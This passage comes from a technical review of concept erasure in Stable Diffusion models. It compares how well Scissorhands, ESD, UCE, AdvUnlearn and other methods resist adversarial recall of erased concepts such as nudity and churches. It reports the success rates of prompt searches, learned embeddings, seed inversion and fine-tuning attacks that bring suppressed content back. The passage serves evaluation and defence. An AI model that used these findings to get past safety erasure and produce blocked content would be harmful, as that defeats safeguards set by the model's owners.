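| Seed from the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Seed from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

Receler's results show how misleading a single test can be. Ring-A-Bell prompts recalled the concept no more often than plain prompts, and embeddings learned on the original model recalled it slightly less often, but inverted seeds brought it back in 94.4% of images. Training against adversarial prompts protected the model from such prompts and, to some extent, from embeddings, but hardly at all from seeds.

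The researchers call the fourth and sixth tests black-box because the tester needs no access to the edited weights while searching. But the tester must still insert a vector or a seed into the edited model, which an ordinary text box doesn't allow. Adding slight noise to the reference pictures made embeddings learned on the original model more effective, raising the figure to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE.

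Seeds produced the highest recall when the prompt was empty. With the concept's name as the prompt, recall was lower, though still above 50% for all three methods when the tester inverted the picture on the edited model. One explanation is that the name triggers the erasure, so an empty prompt avoids it. But an empty prompt also leaves classifier-free guidance with no difference between prompted and unprompted predictions to amplify. The sampler can then retrace the inversion almost exactly and reproduce the picture whether or not the model retains the concept.

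A defence proposed in the same study helps to separate these explanations. It finds the part of the latent where the concept is forming and overwrites that part with fresh noise. For seeds from the edited model with an empty prompt, this reduced the share of pictures showing the concept from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Much of the recalled concept had evidently been in the seed. But UCE still produced it in over half of the pictures. Unless the defence missed some of the relevant area, the model must have filled the overwritten part with the concept from its own weights, guided by the surrounding latent.

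### Training the edited model further

Further training tests what the edited model's weights still contain. A concept that returns after very little training was probably still in the weights in some form. Further training can't show whether some input recalls the concept from the edited model, because it produces a different model.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) applied this test to ESD and UCE, but not to Scissorhands. After light fine-tuning, erased concepts often returned with "substantial visual fidelity". The paper concludes that these methods suppress a concept without fully eliminating it. *M-ErasureBench* cites a similar result by George and colleagues (2025), who revived erased concepts by fine-tuning with a few samples.

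We would expect both results if the methods work by avoidance. But fine-tuning can also teach an image generator a subject it has never seen, such as someone's own dog, sometimes from only a few pictures. If a model can generate churches again after training on pictures of churches, some of that ability may therefore be newly learned. To separate recovery from new learning, researchers need to test whether the model regains the erased concept faster than it learns an unfamiliar one of similar difficulty.

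Training on unrelated pictures avoids this problem. If a model starts to draw churches again after training on pictures without churches, the knowledge can't have come from the new data. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes earlier work in which this happened, and Li and colleagues found the same effect. This test gives clearer evidence that a concept survived in the weights than any other test without prompt search.

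A plausible explanation is that erasure shifts many weights only slightly, and ordinary training pulls them back towards values that suit pictures in general. Scissorhands might be harder to reverse this way because it overwrites some weights outright, but none of these studies tested its resistance to further training on Stable Diffusion.

### Why 200 epochs on a classifier doesn't answer the question

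The only relearning figures for Scissorhands come from image classifiers. Wu and Harandi's CIFAR-100 classifier needed more than 200 epochs to relearn the erased information, which they take as a sign that Scissorhands removed it efficiently. There are several reasons not to expect an image generator to relearn as slowly.

The forgotten images were a random tenth of the training set, drawn from the same 100 classes as the rest. A classifier that never saw those images still labelled 75.1% of them correctly, because it had learned the classes from other examples. The original accuracy was apparently about 98%, so relearning meant memorising the particular images that the classifier couldn't label correctly from other examples. By contrast, someone who wants a church from Stable Diffusion will accept any recognisable one, and the model can draw on what it has learned about towers, windows and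 stone walls.

After Scissorhands, the CIFAR-100 classifier also started from a lower accuracy on the forgotten images, 68.8% compared with 88.6% after SalUn. The 68.8% is below the 75.1% scored by the classifier that never saw those images, so Scissorhands did more than remove their influence. Some of the extra epochs went into making up that difference.

The epochs aren't comparable either. One epoch on CIFAR-100 covers thousands of forgotten images, whereas one epoch on the church pictures covers only a handful. "More than 200" is also only a lower bound, so the classifier might have relearned the forgotten images in 201 epochs or never. Wu and Harandi's main experiments on Stable Diffusion include no relearning test that could replace this figure.

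Wu and Harandi's classifier tests suggest, however, that further training can undo some of the forgetting. When they switched off gradient projection in the repair stage on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten images ended at 98.1% instead of 95.4%, compared with 94.8% for a classifier that never saw them. Much of what trimming had removed came back, even though the training still subtracted the forget loss. Someone who later fine-tunes an edited Stable Diffusion model on their own pictures would have neither gradient projection nor the subtracted loss as a safeguard.

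## Why Scissorhands resists: removal, damage or failed search

The low ASR for Scissorhands could have three causes. The edit may have removed the concept from the weights. It may have damaged the whole generator, so that the model draws churches badly because it now draws everything badly or no longer follows prompts. Or the search may have missed an input that still recalls the concept. Beerens and colleagues favour damage as the explanation, citing image-quality measurements by Zhang and colleagues.

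Each cause predicts something different.

| Cause of the low ASR | Pictures of other things | Learned embeddings | A better prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights lost the concept | Little change, if the removal was precise | Fail | Fails |
| The generator is damaged | Worse, or unrelated to the prompt | Fail if the model can't draw; may work if it only stopped following prompts | Mostly fails |
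| The search missed a working input | Little change | Often work | Often works |

The causes can also combine. Suppose a damaged model draws a recognisable church in only 60% of attempts, even with the best possible input. No search can then exceed a 60% success rate, and a poor search will fall far below that.

### The AdvUnlearn benchmark

To test AdvUnlearn, Zhang and colleagues measured resistance and image quality for eight edited or unedited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each object, GPT-4 wrote 50 prompts that made the unedited model draw it. UnlearnDiffAtk then searched for three tokens to put in front of each prompt, and a standard image classifier judged the images. These are the results for churches.

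| Method | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96 | 16.49 | 0.308 |
| SPM | 94 | 16.76 | 0.310 |
| SalUn | 62 | 17.38 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 60 | 20.95 | 0.300 |
| EraseDiff | 52 | 17.46 | 0.310 |
| Scissorhands | 6 | 68.02 | 0.277 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6 | 18.06 | 0.305 |

Scissorhands and AdvUnlearn both have an ASR of 6%, but Scissorhands has about four times the FID of the unedited model, while AdvUnlearn's FID is only slightly higher than the unedited model's. The two methods' true ASRs may differ, because 6% is only three successes in 50 prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%.

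The tie also disappeared under a stronger search. RECORD recalled churches from AdvUnlearn in 57.0% of pictures, against 8.6% for Scissorhands. AdvUnlearn's 6% was therefore low largely because the earlier search had failed, while the figure for Scissorhands stayed low under the stronger search. The damage Scissorhands does to the model made it more resistant to RECORD, a benefit that the benchmark alone does not show.

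The other three objects show the same loss of quality. Each cell gives ASR in percent, FID and CLIP score.

| Concept | Scissorhands | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 2 / 67.76 / 0.283 | 8 / 17.92 / 0.305 |
| Parachute | 24 / 55.18 / 0.282 | 14 / 17.78 / 0.306 |
| Tench | 8 / 57.66 / 0.280 | 4 / 17.26 / 0.307 |

These quality figures should describe the same Scissorhands models that Beerens and colleagues attacked.

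### The nudity model that ignores its prompts

Zhang and colleagues left Scissorhands and EraseDiff out of their main comparison for nudity because both had an FID above 100, and they give the figures in their appendix.

| Method | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| Scissorhands | 7.04 | 128.53 | 0.235 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11 | 233.31 | 0.180 |
| SalUn | 11.27 | 33.62 | 0.287 |
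| AdvUnlearn | 21.13 | 19.34 | 0.290 |

Both excluded models produced similar pictures whatever the prompt. Excluding them is reasonable, since a generator whose output barely depends on the prompt is of little use, but it changes the ranking. Only SalUn has a lower ASR than AdvUnlearn in the main comparison, while three methods do in the full set.

The way FID works helps to explain such a high figure. It compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the image features in the generated and the real pictures:

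FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, this reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. If a model generates nearly the same image every time, its s is close to zero, and FID rises even if that image looks good. The FID of 128.53 may therefore reflect lost variety as much as poor image quality.

These models barely respond to the prompt but still have CLIP scores of 0.235 and 0.180, so the practical floor is well above zero. Scissorhands' 0.277 for churches is therefore a larger drop from the unedited model's 0.311 than it first appears. It is about 45% of the way down to 0.235 and 26% of the way down to 0.180.

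Wu and Harandi reported a far better FID of 19.45 for their own nudity model. They used 30,000 captions instead of 10,000, and smaller samples tend to raise FID, but only by a few points for the unedited model. SalUn's FIDs in the two studies, 25.06 and 33.62, are also much closer together than those for Scissorhands, so the two Scissorhands models probably differ, perhaps because of different training settings. The prompt and embedding searches used the badly damaged version. It might be much easier to recall erased concepts from a Scissorhands model with an FID near 20.

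### Churches and nudity: the model can still draw them

Learned embeddings produced recognisable churches in 64.6% of the Scissorhands model's pictures, compared with 98.8% for the unedited model with a plain prompt. Damage to the model's ability to draw churches can therefore account for a drop of about a third. The best prompts found by search reached only 8.6%. Most of the gap between 8.6% and 98.8% must come from how the model responds to text, or from the search missing better prompts.

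For nudity, embeddings reached 87.6%, the same as the unedited model. The edited model draws nearly the same picture for every prompt, but it can evidently still draw nudity when given the right embeddings. The edit seems to have damaged the link between prompts and pictures much more than the model's ability to draw.

Removal is a poor explanation for both churches and nudity. An embedding is evidently not enough by itself to supply a missing concept, because the same search on the Scissorhands parachute model succeeded at most 4.8% of the time. The classifier is also unlikely to have mistaken broken pictures for nudity, because it found nudity in only 2.0% of that model's pictures with the plain prompt.

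### Garbage trucks and parachutes: harder to tell

On Scissorhands, the plain prompt for garbage trucks succeeded 9.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for RECORD's prompts. If the weights held nothing about garbage trucks, the name should work no better than other words. Some trace of the concept probably remains, unless the classifier mistook other damaged vehicles for garbage trucks.

The result also suggests that damage can cause a search to fail. RECORD looks for prompts that make the unlearned model's noise estimates match the original model's. A damaged U-Net may not produce a close match for any prompt, and the prompt with the smallest error on noisy latents may not give the best picture after dozens of sampling steps. A search that scored finished pictures would avoid this problem but take much more compute.

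Embeddings did somewhat better, at 18.0%, but most attempts still failed. The failures could mean that the concept was partly removed, that the model has become bad at drawing trucks of any kind, or both.

For parachutes, the results of Beerens and colleagues would fit removal or damage equally well, since no method they tried exceeded an ASR of 4.8%. However, Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 24% (12 of 50 prompts) using UnlearnDiffAtk, which reached only 1.0% in the study by Beerens and colleagues.

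Differences between the tests could explain this. Zhang and colleagues started from 50 varied descriptions, such as "parachute in a desert landscape", and added three tokens to each. Beerens and colleagues had the program optimise 64 tokens and counted every picture separately. In the earlier test, each prompt also had up to 40 chances to succeed if the program checked a picture at each of its 40 iterations. Even so, 12 successes are hard to reconcile with complete removal. They suggest that prompts close to ordinary descriptions can work where long, nearly random ones fail.

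To help distinguish removal from damage, one could ask the model with parachutes erased to draw garbage trucks, and the model with garbage trucks erased to draw parachutes. If both did so normally, general damage could not explain the low ASR. Scissorhands may behave like gradient ascent, which also raises the forget loss and, in Lu and colleagues' tests, harmed the erased concepts far more than the others.

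### More damage did not mean more resistance

Lost image quality does not fully explain why Scissorhands resists recall, because across the four concepts, the models with worse image quality are easier to recall from. FID rises from 55.18 for parachutes to 67.76 for garbage trucks, 68.02 for churches and 128.53 for nudity. The highest ASR with embeddings rises in the same order, from 4.8% to 18.0%, 64.6% and 87.6%.

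Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the concepts differ in difficulty. Parachutes, for example, were also harder to recall with embeddings from most of the other methods. But the ordering is evidence against the simple claim that attacks fail on Scissorhands because its pictures are bad.

EraseDiff's results give the damage explanation more support. Its models with churches, garbage trucks or parachutes erased have FIDs below 20, and RECORD recalled those objects in 15.4% to 61.2% of pictures. RECORD recalled nudity only 2.4% of the time from the model with nudity erased, but that model has an FID of 233.31 and had largely stopped responding to prompts, so the low recall rate should not count as successful erasure.

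Damage can clearly lower an ASR, but not reliably. The effect probably depends on which ability the edit damaged. A model that no longer follows prompts resists prompt searches but may still be vulnerable to embedding attacks, while one that can no longer generate the shapes of vehicles or canopies resists both. FID does not distinguish these two kinds of damage.

### Which steps could cause the damage

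Wu and Harandi studied the effect of each part of Scissorhands on image classifiers. Without the same experiments on Stable Diffusion, we can only infer why its quality fell. The main possible causes are re-initialising weights, raising the forget loss and using a single retain prompt.

Wu and Harandi warn that re-initialisation can harm performance on the data the model should keep, and compare the step to a targeted "lobotomy". In their classifier tests, using more of the forget set to choose which weights to re-initialise lowered accuracy on every kind of data, including the retained images. The larger sample also selected more of the weights that mattered to those images.

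The repair stage on Stable Diffusion was too short to restore the overwritten weights. Wu and Harandi ran five passes through 400 images in batches of 16, which is about 125 updates. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so a weight can move by only about 0.001 over the whole repair. Random starting values for a layer with 1,280 inputs commonly range from −0.028 to 0.028. If trimming used a similar range, most overwritten weights would stay close to their random values, and repair could only compensate with small changes to other weights.

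Raising the forget loss can do harm even without overwriting, as gradient ascent shows. In Wu and Harandi's classifier results, accuracy on retained and new images peaked when λ, the weight on forgetting, was 0.05, which suggests that how strongly the loss is raised matters.

EraseDiff doesn't re-initialise weights, yet its nudity model was even worse than that of Scissorhands, so re-initialisation isn't necessary to ruin a generator. On the four objects, however, EraseDiff's FID stayed between 17.13 and 19.22, while Scissorhands' ranged from 55.18 to 68.02. Re-initialisation could explain that difference, but so could Scissorhands' push on the forget loss. EraseDiff trains towards a fixed wrong answer, which puts a limit on its error that Scissorhands lacks.

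The narrow retain set is the most plausible reason the results for nudity were so much worse than those for objects. The retain images for nudity all showed clothed people, and training a generator on one kind of picture can easily make it draw that kind for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues observed something close to this. EraseDiff shares authors with Scissorhands and may have used a similar retain set.

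An experiment on a different method suggests that the retain set matters. Zhang and colleagues trained ESD's edit of the U-Net against adversarial prompts, with and without a loss term to preserve other images. Adding the term improved FID from 26.48 to 19.88 but raised the ASR for nudity from 43.48% to 64.79%. Part of the resistance without the term therefore seems to have depended on damage to other images, or on training being free to cause it. Scissorhands might show the same pattern with a broader retain set.

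### What FID misses

A normal FID doesn't rule out collateral damage, because FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. If a model generated the same images but matched each to the wrong caption, its FID would not change. The CLIP score would detect that mismatch, but it averages over thousands of everyday captions, so it may barely change when the model loses one concept.

*Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* measures such losses directly. For each erased concept, the researchers chose a harmless concept that often appears with it: "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh and "freshwater" for tench. They generated pictures of the harmless concept and used a CLIP model to compare each picture with the correct word and 80 unrelated object names. The CARE score is the share of pictures for which CLIP ranked the correct word first.

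| Model, after erasing nudity | FID | CLIP score | CARE score for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.12 | 0.3136 | 0.97 |
| MACE | 12.70 | 0.2931 | 0.95 |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.53 | 0.2925 | 0.36 |
| STEREO | 17.83 | 0.2907 | 0.11 |

The erasure methods MACE and AdvUnlearn had almost the same CLIP score, but AdvUnlearn often failed to draw a recognisable person. After MACE erased Van Gogh's style, the model's FID of 12.60 was better than the unedited model's, but its CARE score for stars fell from 0.89 to 0.05.

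Human annotators' counts of the harmless concepts agreed closely with the CARE scores, with a correlation of 0.905. But when a different image-and-text model, SigLIP, computed the scores, AdvUnlearn got 0.80 and the unedited model 0.47, although the paper describes the ranking as consistent. Either the table contains an error or the score depends heavily on the model that computes it. The annotators' counts make it more likely that the loss of people is real, but the size of AdvUnlearn's loss is uncertain.

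The study did not test Scissorhands, whose CARE score should not be inferred from its FID. But the study does change the comparison with AdvUnlearn. Nobody measured whether AdvUnlearn can still draw towers, chapels or stained glass after erasing churches, so the model may be more damaged than its FID of 18.06 suggests. AdvUnlearn's CARE score was 0.66 when the study tested it on tench, compared with 0.95 for the unedited model.

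Damage can also affect how a model combines concepts it can still generate. A model might draw a good cup and a good book but put the cup beside the book when the prompt specifies on top of it. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) therefore compares unlearned models on object fidelity, compositional structure and semantic consistency, and controls for differences caused only by random sampling. FID can easily miss an error like the misplaced cup, since the features of the whole image set may hardly change.

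### When a loss of quality is acceptable

A defender of Scissorhands could reply that if a concept is harmful enough, keeping people from generating it may justify somewhat worse pictures. Whether it does depends on what the model is for.

The loss of quality is acceptable when the edited model still does the job its owner needs and resists better than a less damaged model would. It also matters who can obtain the original weights. A company that runs its own generator can make its users accept poorer pictures, but if anyone can download the original model, people who dislike the edited version can keep using the original. Erasure that greatly reduces quality may then protect very little.

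A company that lets users enter only text prompts would benefit from using Scissorhands to erase churches or garbage trucks, because it resisted prompt searches for these concepts far better than AdvUnlearn did. The company would still need to check that a model with an FID near 68 suits its purpose. The nudity model is a poor choice for almost any use because it barely responds to prompts, and learned embeddings still recall nudity.

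## Whether editing near the U-Net bottleneck makes recall harder

Scissorhands might also resist recall because of where it edits the U-Net, but no published study seems to have tested this directly, and most of the indirect evidence is against it. The reasoning is that if a picture's meaning takes shape at the bottleneck, changing weights there might remove a concept more thoroughly than changing them elsewhere.

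### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from the first version of a paper by Beerens and colleagues, posted in February 2025. They wrote that most of the erasure methods they compared modify weights "near the U-net bottleneck", and gave this as their reason for recording activations there. They did not use it to explain why Scissorhands resists recall, and they did not measure where any method had changed the weights. In the May 2025 revision, they dropped the remark and justified the same recordings by citing earlier research on bottleneck activations.

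The remark describes the methods poorly. UCE and ESD-x edit the U-Net's 16 cross-attention layers, only one of which is in the middle block. Scissorhands chooses weights by their scores, regardless of where they are in the network.

The remark is more accurate as a statement about the number of weights, because most of the U-Net's weights are near the bottleneck anyway. The table shows the total layer sizes in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The third column covers the key and value matrices, the ones UCE edits.

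| Part of the U-Net | Cross-attention layers | Share of key and value weights | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle block (8 by 8 grid) | 1 | 10% | 11% |
| Innermost stages (8 by 8) | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| Next stages (16 by 16) | 5 | 51% | 46% |
| Next stages (32 by 32) | 5 | 26% | 13% |
| Outermost stages (64 by 64) | 5 | 13% | 3% |

More than four fifths of the U-Net's weights are near the bottleneck, if "near" means in layers that operate on 8×8 or 16×16 grids. An edit to randomly chosen weights would therefore fall mostly in that region.

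### Where Scissorhands probably changes the weights

Neither Wu and Harandi nor Beerens and colleagues report how many weights Scissorhands changed in each block, but anyone with the original and edited weights could count them. The repair stage moves a weight by only about 0.001, while overwriting a large weight usually changes it by much more, so a threshold between the two would identify most of the overwritten weights. A fair comparison would divide each block's count by the number of weights in the block, because otherwise the largest blocks would have the highest counts for almost every method.

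Scissorhands may overwrite few weights in the middle block. Its trimming step targets the weights whose deletion should matter most. Kim and colleagues deleted the entire middle block without noticeably harming the pictures, so most of its weights should get low scores. This is only a guess, because Scissorhands scores weights on the forget set, whereas Kim and colleagues judged ordinary pictures. Individual weights could also matter even if deleting the whole block does little, because their effects can cancel out.

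The same deletion result limits what an edit to the middle block alone could achieve. If the original model can draw a church without that block, the other weights must contain enough information to do so. An edit to the block could still suppress churches by passing disruptive activations to the later layers, but someone with the weights could delete the block and probably get the churches back. An easy check would be to delete the block from the unedited model and prompt it for churches.

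Some other methods that can edit the bottleneck resist recall less well than Scissorhands. EraseDiff and SalUn can also change weights at any depth of the U-Net, yet RECORD recalled churches from them far more often than from Scissorhands. Editing the bottleneck is therefore not enough to prevent recall, unless EraseDiff and SalUn happened to leave it almost unchanged.

### What happens at the bottleneck during recall

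Beerens and colleagues compared bottleneck activations in edited and original models. They gave the original model the prompt "a painting in the style of van Gogh" and recorded the path that activations in the middle block and the last downsampling block followed over successive sampling steps. They then recorded the paths of edited models, both with the same prompt and with prompts that RECORD had found, averaging the paths from RECORD's prompts over 20 successful recalls. For comparison, they also gave the original model a closely related prompt, about Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and an unrelated one, about a sports car.

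They used cosine similarity to measure how close each path stayed to the original Van Gogh path. When the edited models recalled the style, their paths were as far from it as the path for the sports car. With the plain prompt, their paths stayed much closer, but the pictures no longer looked like Van Goghs. Similarity at the bottleneck therefore poorly predicted whether a picture would show the style.

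Beerens and colleagues conclude that an edited model can reach the erased style by a path far from the original one, so the erasure methods that edit the U-Net suppress the style without removing it. The recalled pictures already support the claim that these methods only suppress the style. It is less clear what the activations add, because both the prompts and the models differed. RECORD's prompts are strings of largely unrelated tokens, which might produce unusual activations in any model. Giving the same strings to the original model would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the erasure, as would giving the edited models similar strings that fail to recall the style.

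Style is also awkward to study at the bottleneck, because it can reach the picture through the U-Net's skip connections. *DuMo* (2025), which presents an erasure method that works through these connections, cites an earlier finding that they provide more of the picture's style and fine detail, while the main path provides more of its structure. A recalled Van Gogh could show a different scene from the original picture, and so have different bottleneck activations, but still get its brushwork through the skip connections. A church or a parachute depends more on structure, so it might give a different result.

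The experiment provides no evidence about Scissorhands, because none of the Scissorhands models had erased Van Gogh's style. It also can't show where any method changed the weights. A change in the first layer of the U-Net affects the activations in every later layer, so unusual activations at the bottleneck don't mean the edit happened there.

### How much meaning the bottleneck carries

Interest in the bottleneck began with research on image editing. According to *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), Kwon and colleagues showed that bottleneck activations can serve as a semantic representation of the image. Researchers often call the space of these activations h-space. Adding a suitable vector to the activations can, for example, make many different faces smile.

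This shows that a change at the bottleneck can steer a picture, at least in the models they studied. But the bottleneck's weights may not hold what the model needs to draw a smile, since the later layers still have to turn the vector into lips and teeth. In Stable Diffusion, Schaerf and colleagues found that substituting the bottleneck's activations had almost no visible effect.

Surkov and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study individual blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a newer and faster model related to Stable Diffusion 1.4. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as bare skin or a cartoon style. Surkov and colleagues applied the autoencoders to the difference between a block's output and its input, so the features describe what that block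 adds.

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, summarise what the four blocks in that study do:

| Block | Position | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Before the bottleneck | Controls overall composition |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Captures low-level semantics |
| up.0.0 | After the bottleneck | Adds structural detail |
| up.0.1 | After the bottleneck | Refines colour and style |

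The bottleneck has the vaguest role of the four blocks, and the blocks around it seem to affect the picture at least as much. Beerens and colleagues borrowed the block names from this work, but the same name can refer to different depths in the two models. In SDXL-Turbo, down.2.1 comes directly before the middle block, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 has another stage between them.

Xiahou and colleagues used such features to choose where to erase a concept. They scored each feature by taking its share of a block's total activation on prompts that include the concept and subtracting its share on prompts that don't. If a feature accounts for 6% of the activation on prompts that include nudity and 1% on other prompts, its score is 0.05. They then trained only the block with the highest-scoring feature to match outputs produced with the concept's features suppressed.

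The features for nudity were strongest in down.2.1, and suppressing one of them removed nudity from the picture. For churches, suppressing any one of the five most active features was not enough to remove them. The nudity result is probably the best support for the idea that editing near the bottleneck helps, although it comes from SDXL-Turbo and only four blocks were considered.

Averaged over four concepts, the method's forgetting success rate on SDXL-Turbo was 36.34 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Choosing the right block may have contributed, but the competing methods also had different training objectives and most were developed on slower models, so this comparison doesn't show how much the choice of block mattered.

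### Where models store concepts

Causal tracing finds the layers that matter for a concept more directly. Researchers run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that no longer produces the concept. They copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If the concept returns, that layer's output was enough to restore it.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu et al., 2023) applied this technique to the U-Net layers and the text encoder, for attributes such as objects, style and colour. A follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), extended it to more models. Knowledge about these attributes was spread densely across the U-Net layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but in SD-XL, a larger model, only about 5% of the layers had a causal effect.

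Stable Diffusion 1.4 has the same U-Net design as version 1.5, so its knowledge of churches is probably spread out too. If so, there is no particular reason to edit the bottleneck, and a method like Scissorhands, which can overwrite important weights throughout the network, is a better fit.

Even a whole layer may be too coarse a unit, because each cross-attention layer contains several heads that compute attention separately. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) score every head for its importance to a concept, then check the scores by weakening the heads in order of importance. A study that compares only blocks would miss differences between heads in the same block.

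Causal tracing gave a much clearer result for the text encoder than for the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, only one location in the encoder mattered, and it was in the first self-attention layer. The follow-up found no such location in SD-XL or DeepFloyd, and concluded that it appears only when a model uses a CLIP text encoder by itself.

Even when researchers know where a model represents a concept, editing there may not be the best way to erase it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tested this with nudity. Editing only the first self-attention layer with Basu and colleagues' method reduced the share of unsafe images on a set of I2P prompts from 24.81% to 7.09%. When Lee and colleagues instead trained the first block's output towards random vectors, the share fell to 0.75%, but the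 CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. The early layers evidently held features that many other concepts depend on.

Their own method, HiRM, still changes only the first block's weights, but its objective applies to the output of the last block, where the full meaning of a prompt forms. A method can therefore change weights in one place and measure the effect in another. The same is true in the U-Net, where a method could alter the bottleneck's activations without changing any of the bottleneck's weights.

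### The nearest controlled comparisons

Zhang and colleagues made the closest comparison of editing locations with the same objective. They applied both ESD and AdvUnlearn to the U-Net and to the text encoder to erase nudity, then used UnlearnDiffAtk to search for prompts that would recall the erased concept.

| Method | Part edited | ASR (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24 | 18.18 |
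| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

The ESD figures are hard to interpret because image quality changed so much. The two AdvUnlearn models have almost the same FID, but the one with the edited text encoder has an ASR 44 percentage points lower. The percentages fit a test of 142 prompts, which would mean 30 successful recalls from that model and 92 from the other. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the location of an edit can clearly affect recall.

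However, the comparison is between the text encoder and the U-Net, not two parts of the U-Net. The text encoder is also much smaller, and every prompt passes through it before reaching the U-Net. Editing it can therefore block prompts without removing the concept from the U-Net, which is why learned embeddings still recalled nudity from AdvUnlearn almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the text encoder's layers AdvUnlearn trained, starting with the first. For nudity, training only the first few layers gave too little protection, and training more improved it. For objects and styles, the first layer alone was enough. Adding layers changes both how much is edited and where, so this test can't separate the two effects. But the difference between nudity and the other concepts suggests there may be no single best place to edit.

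Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, varied the strength of an edit by depth within the U-Net. Their method changes the key and value matrices in cross-attention, as UCE does, but only in directions that the concepts to be kept hardly use. To find those directions, it puts the embeddings of these concepts into a matrix C and calculates the eigenvectors of C Cᵀ. The edit may use only eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a threshold ε:

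P = U Uᵀ

Here the columns of U are the permitted eigenvectors, and P projects the edit onto them. A larger ε permits more directions and therefore a stronger edit. HOSE uses a small ε in early layers, which mainly handle textures and edges. It uses a larger ε in later layers, where Wei and colleagues found that concepts overlap less.

They compared this with using one threshold throughout. The second column below gives the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from the I2P prompts. The CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

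| Edit | Body parts detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 32.57 | 26.38 |
| Small threshold in every layer | 178 | 31.26 | 26.20 |
| Large threshold in every layer | 54 | 40.28 | 25.25 |
| HOSE, threshold varies by depth | 116 | 34.87 | 26.12 |

HOSE's count of 116 is exactly halfway between the counts for the two uniform edits. The midpoints of their quality scores are an FID of 35.77 and a CLIP score of 25.73, and HOSE did slightly better on both. If the trade-off between erasure and quality is roughly linear, varying the edit by depth preserved quality slightly better than a uniform edit would have for the same amount of erasure.

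Varying the edit by depth may have made recall harder for Ring-A-Bell's prompt search, but it made no real difference against P4D's. SPEED, an existing method, restricts its edits by projection as HOSE does, but treats all layers alike. With Ring-A-Bell's prompts, NudeNet detected 42 body parts in SPEED's pictures and 19 in HOSE's. With P4D's prompts, it detected 18 in SPEED's and 19 in HOSE's.

Wei and colleagues suggest that P4D exploits low-level features that their cautious edits to early layers left intact. They did not test this explanation, but it suggests that when an edit is concentrated in one region, recall may work through the rest of the network. They count depth from the U-Net's input to its output, so their late layers are not necessarily the ones nearest the bottleneck.

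### An experiment that would test the bottleneck directly

A proper test would apply the same objective to different parts of the U-Net, edit the same number of weights in each, and compare recall at the same image quality. The outermost stages hold only about 29 million weights, so 20 million could be edited in every region in the table at the start of this section. One version of the model would be edited in the middle block, others in the stages at each resolution, and another in 20 million weights chosen at random from the whole U-Net. The random version is the most important control, because it shows how well an edit resists recall when its location is random.

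The researchers would adjust the strength of each edit until the models had similar FIDs and CLIP scores on unrelated prompts. They should also limit the overall size of the weight changes, since two edits to the same number of weights can differ greatly in size. Editing some regions may be unable to erase the concept at that quality, which would itself be a useful result. Each version would need several training runs, because a single run could be unusually good or bad.

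Researchers could then try to recall churches, parachutes, nudity and Van Gogh's style from every model with the same prompt and embedding searches. If the bottleneck is a particularly good place to edit, both searches should succeed less often against edits there than against the random edits. If the bottleneck edits resist only the prompt search, they have probably weakened the link between text and image without removing the concept. If the differences disappear once image quality is equal, the earlier resistance probably came from damage to the model.

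For Scissorhands, the experiment should vary where weights are trimmed separately from where they are repaired. One group of models could have the weights in a single region overwritten with random values and then be repaired throughout the U-Net, as in the original method. Another group could be trimmed the same way but repaired only in that region. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether the location of the random weights or of the later training mattered.

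Editing several regions together could also have effects that tests of single regions miss. *SharedSAE* (2026), which describes a way to suppress a concept at several U-Net blocks during generation, notes that intervening in an early block changes the features in later ones. Two weak edits might therefore reinforce each other or partly cancel out.

As a first step that requires no training, researchers could take the existing Scissorhands models, put the original weights back into one region at a time, and repeat the recall tests. If restoring the middle block made churches much easier to recall, the changes there must have contributed to the resistance. If restoring it made no difference but restoring the outer stages did, that would be evidence against the bottleneck explanation. A failure to make recall easier would be harder to interpret, since the repaired weights elsewhere may not work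 well with the original ones.

### Models without a bottleneck

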